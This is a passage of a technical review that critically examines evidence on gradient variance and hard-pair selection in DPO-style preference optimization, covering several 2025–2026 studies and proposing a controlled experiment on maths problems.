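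The argument over hard pairs mostly concerns gradient variance, $\mathbb{E}\lVert g-\mathbb{E}[g]\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the gradient from one batch and the parameters stay fixed. Estimating it doesn't require storing thousands of enormous gradients. Two independent batches at the same checkpoint, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, give unbiased estimates of both the variance and the squared signal:

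$$\widehat{V} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2, \qquad \widehat{S} = g_1^\top g_2$$

Each estimate is rough, so a researcher would average many of them.

### Differences between repeated runs

Seed variance is the easiest of the four to measure, though it takes the most compute. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with five seeds in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. Ordinary DPO had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.0 on Arena-Hard. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports 1.4 points for SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.5 for its own method, over three seeds each. Many comparisons of selection rules use single runs, and with spreads like these, a one-point difference between two such runs is weak evidence.

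With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, so the difference between 1.4 and 0.5 may be due to chance. The MC-PO results are stronger evidence, because the method had a smaller standard deviation than DPO with random rejected responses in all six comparisons. In two of them, DPO's standard deviation was more than seven times as large, and a ratio above about six would be unusual by chance. Favouring hard rejected responses may therefore make results more repeatable, although MC-PO samples rejected responses and doesn't always choose the hardest.

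When each condition has few runs, pooling standard deviations across conditions helps estimate the variance between seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats every training stage with three seeds on each of eleven data mixtures, then combines the eleven standard deviations into one number. DPO generally reduced sensitivity to the seed, but the experiments compare training stages, not ways of choosing pairs.

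### Preference variance within a prompt

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, ask which prompts are worth labelling. They define a prompt's preference variance by drawing two responses from the model and computing the probability that the first beats the second:

$$\text{PVar}_\theta[x] = \text{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sigma\big(u_\theta(y_i\mid x)-u_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

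Every pair counts in both orders, so the mean preference probability is always 0.5, and the variance is the average squared distance from 0.5. It ranges from 0, when every probability is 0.5, to 0.25, when every probability is 0 or 1.

In practice, Guo and colleagues sample five responses per prompt and replace the implicit rewards with scores $r_i$ from a fixed reward model:

$$\widehat{\text{PVar}}[x] = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

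These invented rewards show how the estimate differs from the gap between the best and worst response.

| Rewards of the five responses | Widest gap | Preference variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.003 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.093 |
| 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 4 | 0.129 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.139 |

One unusual response can create a wide gap, but that response is in only four of the ten pairs. Preference variance is highest when many pairs have a clear winner.

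The main theorem limits the size of a prompt's DPO gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\rVert \leq C(x,\theta)\,\text{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}$$

$C$ depends on $\beta$, the response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The proof separates pairs with probabilities within $c$ of 0.5 from the rest. The first group contributes at most a multiple of $c$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how common the other pairs can be, so they contribute at most the same multiple of $\text{PVar}/c^2$. Choosing $c$ to minimize the sum of these two bounds produces the cube root. The resulting limit is loose, because cutting the preference variance to an eighth only halves the limit.

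More seriously, the theorem implies that DPO training could never start. Before training, every implicit reward is zero, so every preference probability is 0.5 and the preference variance is zero. By the theorem, the DPO gradient would then be zero too. The error comes from the proof, which draws both responses independently from the model and ignores which one the judge preferred. In actual DPO, a pair with equal implicit rewards still has a gradient weight of 0.5.

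A weaker version of the claim holds if the judge's preferences replace the model's. Suppose a judge prefers response A to response B with probability 0.9. At the start of training, the average push towards A is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. With a probability of 0.55, it is only 0.05. So a prompt on which the judge is nearly indifferent gives little average gradient early in training, and the estimate from reward scores captures that. Guo and colleagues give a second theorem connecting this estimate to the model's own preference variance, but its error term is too large for the theorem to be useful. A disagreement of 0.125 between the implicit reward and the reward model on any one response adds as much to the error term as the largest possible preference variance.

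They ranked prompts by estimated preference variance and trained on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. They paired each prompt's highest-reward response with its lowest-reward one. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard for the high-variance, random and low-variance halves, in that order.

| Model | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
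| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 36.2 / 34.9 / 34.8 | 32.2 / 31.0 / 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 / 33.6 / 32.9 | 30.0 / 28.8 / 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 31.2 / 31.0 / 30.1 | 19.6 / 17.7 / 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 / 29.1 / 28.2 | 20.4 / 18.0 / 16.7 |

Training on high-variance prompts gave the highest score in every comparison, beating random prompts by an average of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. Guo and colleagues report a standard error of one to two points, so few of the individual differences are convincing, but the pattern held when they repeated the experiments with $\beta = 0.01$. Low-variance prompts did only slightly worse than random ones.

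Selecting by preference variance also beat selecting by the widest reward gap, with reward models of one, three and eight billion parameters. In the length-adjusted results, the advantage was largest with the three-billion-parameter model, at 2.1 and 1.7 points on two datasets, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 with the smallest. These results don't support Guo and colleagues' claim that the advantage grew when they used the smallest, least reliable model.

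Another test used UltraFeedback's original labels. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-adjusted win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The test didn't include training on a random 10%, so the gain might come from training for a tenth as many updates. The full run's best checkpoint also reached 32.5%, which makes simple overtraining less likely but doesn't rule it out.

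These results don't test hard-pair mining, because Guo and colleagues select prompts and then use each prompt's max-min pair, which is usually an easy one. Their loss curves also don't measure gradient variance. Loss fell fastest on high-variance prompts, but pairs from those prompts tend to have wider reward gaps, and a model learns such pairs quickly. A developer could combine prompt selection with hard-pair mining by choosing high-variance prompts first and then mining a hard pair within each.

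### Batches with a wide spread of margins

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, left the pairs alone and changed how they grouped them into batches. They defined a pair's margin as the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, then built $n$ batches as follows:

1. Sort all pairs by margin.
2. Deal them out in turn, so that the first batch gets pairs 1, $n+1$, $2n+1$ and so on.
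3. Pick two pairs from different batches at random, and swap them if this raises the total margin variance within batches.
4. Repeat until the improvement becomes negligible.

Dealing six pairs with margins of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 into two batches gives {−5, −1, 3} and {−3, 1, 5}. For comparison, Ru and colleagues also minimised the variance, which would give {−5, −3, −1} and {1, 3, 5}. They trained four small models on 8,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF and measured how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's. The table gives these percentages, adjusted for length.

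| Model | Similar margins in a batch | Random batches | Widely spread margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 49.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 49.7 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 56.7 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 54.7 | 55.8 | 59.7 |

The order is the same for all four models, but the sizes of the differences are puzzling. On the smaller Llama model, the average margin variance within a batch was 516 with similar margins, 20,158 with random batches and 21,793 with spread margins. Across the four models, the roughly fortyfold increase in variance from similar to random batches added 1.5 points on average, while the further 7% to 8% increase from random to spread batches added 3.1. If margin variance caused the improvement, the first step should have mattered far more. The error ranges on the raw win rates, about 1.8 points, match what sampling 805 test questions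 would produce, so they don't cover differences between training runs.

The overall margin variance equals the average variance within batches plus the variance of the batch averages, so random batches can't be far from the maximum within-batch variance. Reaching that maximum means making the batch averages equal. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. If a pair's gradient depends on its margin, giving every batch the same mixture of margins makes the batches' gradients more alike, so greater margin variance within batches would go with lower gradient variance between them.

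The loss curves fit this account. Training loss on the smaller Llama model was much smoother with spread margins than with similar ones. But some of that smoothness is to be expected anyway, because the average loss varies less from batch to batch when every batch contains a similar mixture of margins.

The margins may also be a poor measure of difficulty because, as with DynamicPO's rule, they probably depend more on length. Their standard deviation of about 140 is very large for a difference in log-probability, and Ru and colleagues neither divide by length nor subtract the reference model's score.

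Batches made only of hard pairs will not necessarily fail. In the similar-margin runs, one batch contained only low margins and another only high ones, so the updates differed from batch to batch. With mining, every batch is hard. The margins would also vary much more than in the similar-margin batches, which had only about 3% of the variance of random ones. If each prompt has four preferred and four rejected scores drawn from the same two bell curves, the hardest pair's margin varies between prompts about half as much as a random pair's. Mining therefore narrows the range of margins, but the batches could still resemble one another.

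*RMO* also tested filtering the training data. Ru and colleagues trained a stand-in model on the full dataset, removed pairs whose margin started negative and fell further, and then removed some of the pairs whose margin was still close to zero. (The printed formula presumably gives the chance of removing a pair, since reading it as the chance of keeping one would keep the small margins and drop the large ones.) With random batches, filtering about 6% of the pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2.8 points on average, nearly as much as rearranging the batches did. Mining would tend to select many of the pairs that this filter removes.

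### Variance of the gradient's size

Two studies report gradient variance for language models, but both measure the variance of the gradient's norm, which is its size. If the gradient kept the same size and reversed direction with every batch, this measure would be zero.

Li and colleagues start from the two factors of the DPO gradient, the weight $w$ and the bracketed direction $b$. Ignoring the dependence between them, the variance for one pair is roughly

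$$\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\text{Tr Var}(b) + \mathbb{E}\lVert b\rVert^2\,\text{Var}(w)$$

Mining raises the average weight, which increases the first term, and it may make the weights more uniform, which would reduce the second.

One paper trained a model on UltraFeedback for one epoch and grouped the pairs by prompt complexity and by how clearly a judge separated the two responses. The variance of the gradient norm was about three times as high for complex prompts as for simple ones, and 1.7 to 2.0 times as high for pairs labeled "high" on distinguishability as for those labeled "low". The paper uses "high" both for a wide reward gap and for a high difficulty rank, which means a narrow gap. Its discussion suggests the second meaning, in which case closely scored pairs gave noisier gradients.

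Li and colleagues' explanation is doubtful under either reading, because a model margin near zero gives a steady weight near 0.5. They argue that when two responses are close in quality, the margin stays near zero and the weight swings between 0 and 1. Their measurements also don't isolate hardness as mining defines it, because they grouped pairs by a judge's scores and recorded the gradients while the parameters were changing.

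*A Unified Pair-GRPO Family* (Yu, 2026) reports the most striking figures, but they are not evidence about mining because neither of the two methods it tests selects difficult pairs. Both are variants of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Yu's variants train on preference pairs instead. The "soft" variant gives the preferred response a reward of +1 and the rejected one −1. The "hard" variant sets explicit limits on the update, which moves a small amount of probability from the rejected response to the preferred one and is meant to leave all other probabilities unchanged.

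| Method | Variance of gradient norm | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.087 | 76.3% |
| Soft-Pair-GRPO | 0.059 | 77.8% |
| DPO | 0.052 | 78.5% |
| ORPO (another preference loss) | 0.048 | 79.1% |
| Hard-Pair-GRPO | 0.031 | 81.9% |

These methods use different losses, whose gradients may differ in scale. Multiplying GRPO's loss by 0.6 would multiply the variance of its gradient norm by 0.36, giving 0.031, the same as Hard-Pair-GRPO, without making the gradient's direction any more reliable. Hard-Pair-GRPO also shifts less and less probability throughout training.

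Yu's variance proofs are verbal sketches. Yu asserts in one that the noise from the two responses cancels, without calculating the covariance, and in another that removing irrelevant responses must reduce noise. The hard variant's formula is also difficult to apply to text. It first moves a probability of 0.02, but any particular long response usually has a probability far below that, so the rejected response's target would be zero. A separate table lists the soft variant's win rate as 79.4% instead of 77.8%, with no explanation.

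### The nearest comparison of selection rules

No published experiment appears to have measured gradient variance in a language model under hardest-pair, random and all-pairs selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random selection in online DPO, but it reports variance between seeds, not gradient variance. Huang and colleagues use the variance of the update noise as an indicator of convergence in their idealised proof of a speed-up.

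The closest study is by Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RIMS*. It includes RoseRAG, which does true hard-pair mining by likelihood, except that it scores the responses only once, before training. Tian and colleagues replace the selection with a soft maximum and minimum that they recompute at every update. For the rejected log-likelihoods $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the combined score is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\tau \ell_j}$$

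This is the soft maximum from GroupDPO's softmax loss with an added setting, $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ gives the hardest response a larger share of the push. In the earlier eight-response group, $\tau = 1$ would give the hardest negative the same share as GroupDPO's loss does, but would raise the hardest positive's share of the upward push from 35% to 60%.

Their theorem concerns how the gradient varies when the model generates a fresh group of responses to the same prompt. A small change in the group can make strict mining jump to a different pair with a very different gradient, whereas the soft version shifts its weights gradually. They prove that strict mining has the higher gradient variance, but only under the assumptions that the jumps are large and frequent enough and the soft weights stable enough. An experiment would have to test whether real groups meet those conditions.

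Their main experiments measure accuracy instead. They trained two small models to answer questions from retrieved documents that may be irrelevant, and tested each on 500 questions per dataset. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Hardest pair (RoseRAG) | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, HotPotQA | 29.0 | 36.6 | 39.0 |
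| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 15.2 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MultiHopRAG | 7.4 | 45.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MuSiQue | 7.6 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HotPotQA | 39.2 | 41.4 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 19.4 | 32.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiHopRAG | 15.6 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MuSiQue | 9.6 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Training on the hardest pair worked well, but soft selection matched or beat it every time. With 500 questions, each score above 30% has a standard error of about two points, so only the 7.2-point difference on MultiHopRAG is clearly larger than chance would explain. On that dataset, training on the hardest pair scored 45.4. Giving all responses equal weight scored 48.0 with three preferred and three rejected responses and 50.6 with four of each, while soft selection scored 50.8 and 52.4.

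Soft selection is still close to mining, though. Tian and colleagues adjust $\tau$ so that the soft maximum exceeds the true one by at most a chosen amount, and 1 worked best on HotPotQA. If the hardest of four responses leads the next by 10 in log-likelihood, that setting still gives it at least 80% of the gradient. The advantage over RoseRAG may also come from rescoring the responses during training. The study has no random-pair arm, so it can't show whether hardness helped at all.

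### A direct test

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) is a good model for the missing experiment. Sakib used GRPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model to use software tools that sometimes failed. In one arm, all attempts at the same task faced the same simulated failures, and in the other, each attempt faced its own. Sakib then measured gradient variance at eight frozen checkpoints under both arrangements. Sharing the noise across attempts lowered the variance by 40% to 63% when the noise came from tool failures and by 21% to 30% when it came from grading errors.

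Training still didn't become reliably faster. Neither type of noise met Sakib's main preregistered criterion for learning speed, though final success with tool failures averaged 5.1 points higher over three seeds. He also constructs a small example in which sharing noise makes reward comparisons 9% less variable but more than doubles the gradient variance. A test of mining should therefore measure the gradient itself, then check separately whether the model learns more.

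Mathematics problems would suit such a test because a program can check the answers. A model of one to three billion parameters could generate four correct and four incorrect responses to each problem. The experiment needs three arms, and the pass counts from the worked example determine how many prompts each arm can use for the same compute.

| Selection rule | Forward-pass equivalents per prompt | Prompts per update |
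|---|---|---|
| Hardest pair, rescored at every update | 14 | 96 |
| Random pair | 6 | 224 |
| All 16 pairs | 24 | 56 |

A second comparison should give every arm 96 prompts, to separate the effect of the selection rule from that of having more prompts. Each arm also needs its own tuned learning rate, because mining produces larger gradients.

A researcher could inject label errors by swapping the labels of one correct and one incorrect response in 0%, 10% or 20% of the groups. After a swap, nine of the group's 16 pairs are still labelled correctly, six pair two correct or two incorrect responses, and one is reversed. Mining will tend to choose the reversed pair. At a swap rate of 20%, random selection would pick a reversed pair for 1.25% of prompts, while mining could pick one for up to 20%. The swaps need to happen before selection because flipping labels afterwards would hide this weakness.

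The gradient measurements would use the same frozen checkpoints for every arm, from several points in training. The first should come after a short warm-up, because all margins are equal at the start. At each checkpoint, 100 pairs of batches per arm would estimate the variance to within about 14%, even if all the noise lay along a single direction. Generating new responses to the same prompts would show how much of the variance comes from the group of responses, which is the part Tian and colleagues' theorem covers.

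The researcher should also compute a target gradient $g_*$ from all pairs on separate prompts with correct labels. The average of $g^\top g_*$ measures how quickly a small step would reduce the loss on new problems. Dividing it by the square root of the gradient variance gives a score that doesn't depend on the scale of the gradient. If mined batches score higher than random ones with the same number of prompts and correct labels, the model learns more per example from hard pairs. If mined batches only have larger gradients, a higher learning rate would have the same effect.

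Finally, each arm would need full training runs, with accuracy plotted against both updates and compute. Five seeds might be enough to compare average accuracy, but to compare variance across seeds, the researcher would need about 17 runs of each arm for a good chance of detecting a twofold difference in standard deviation.
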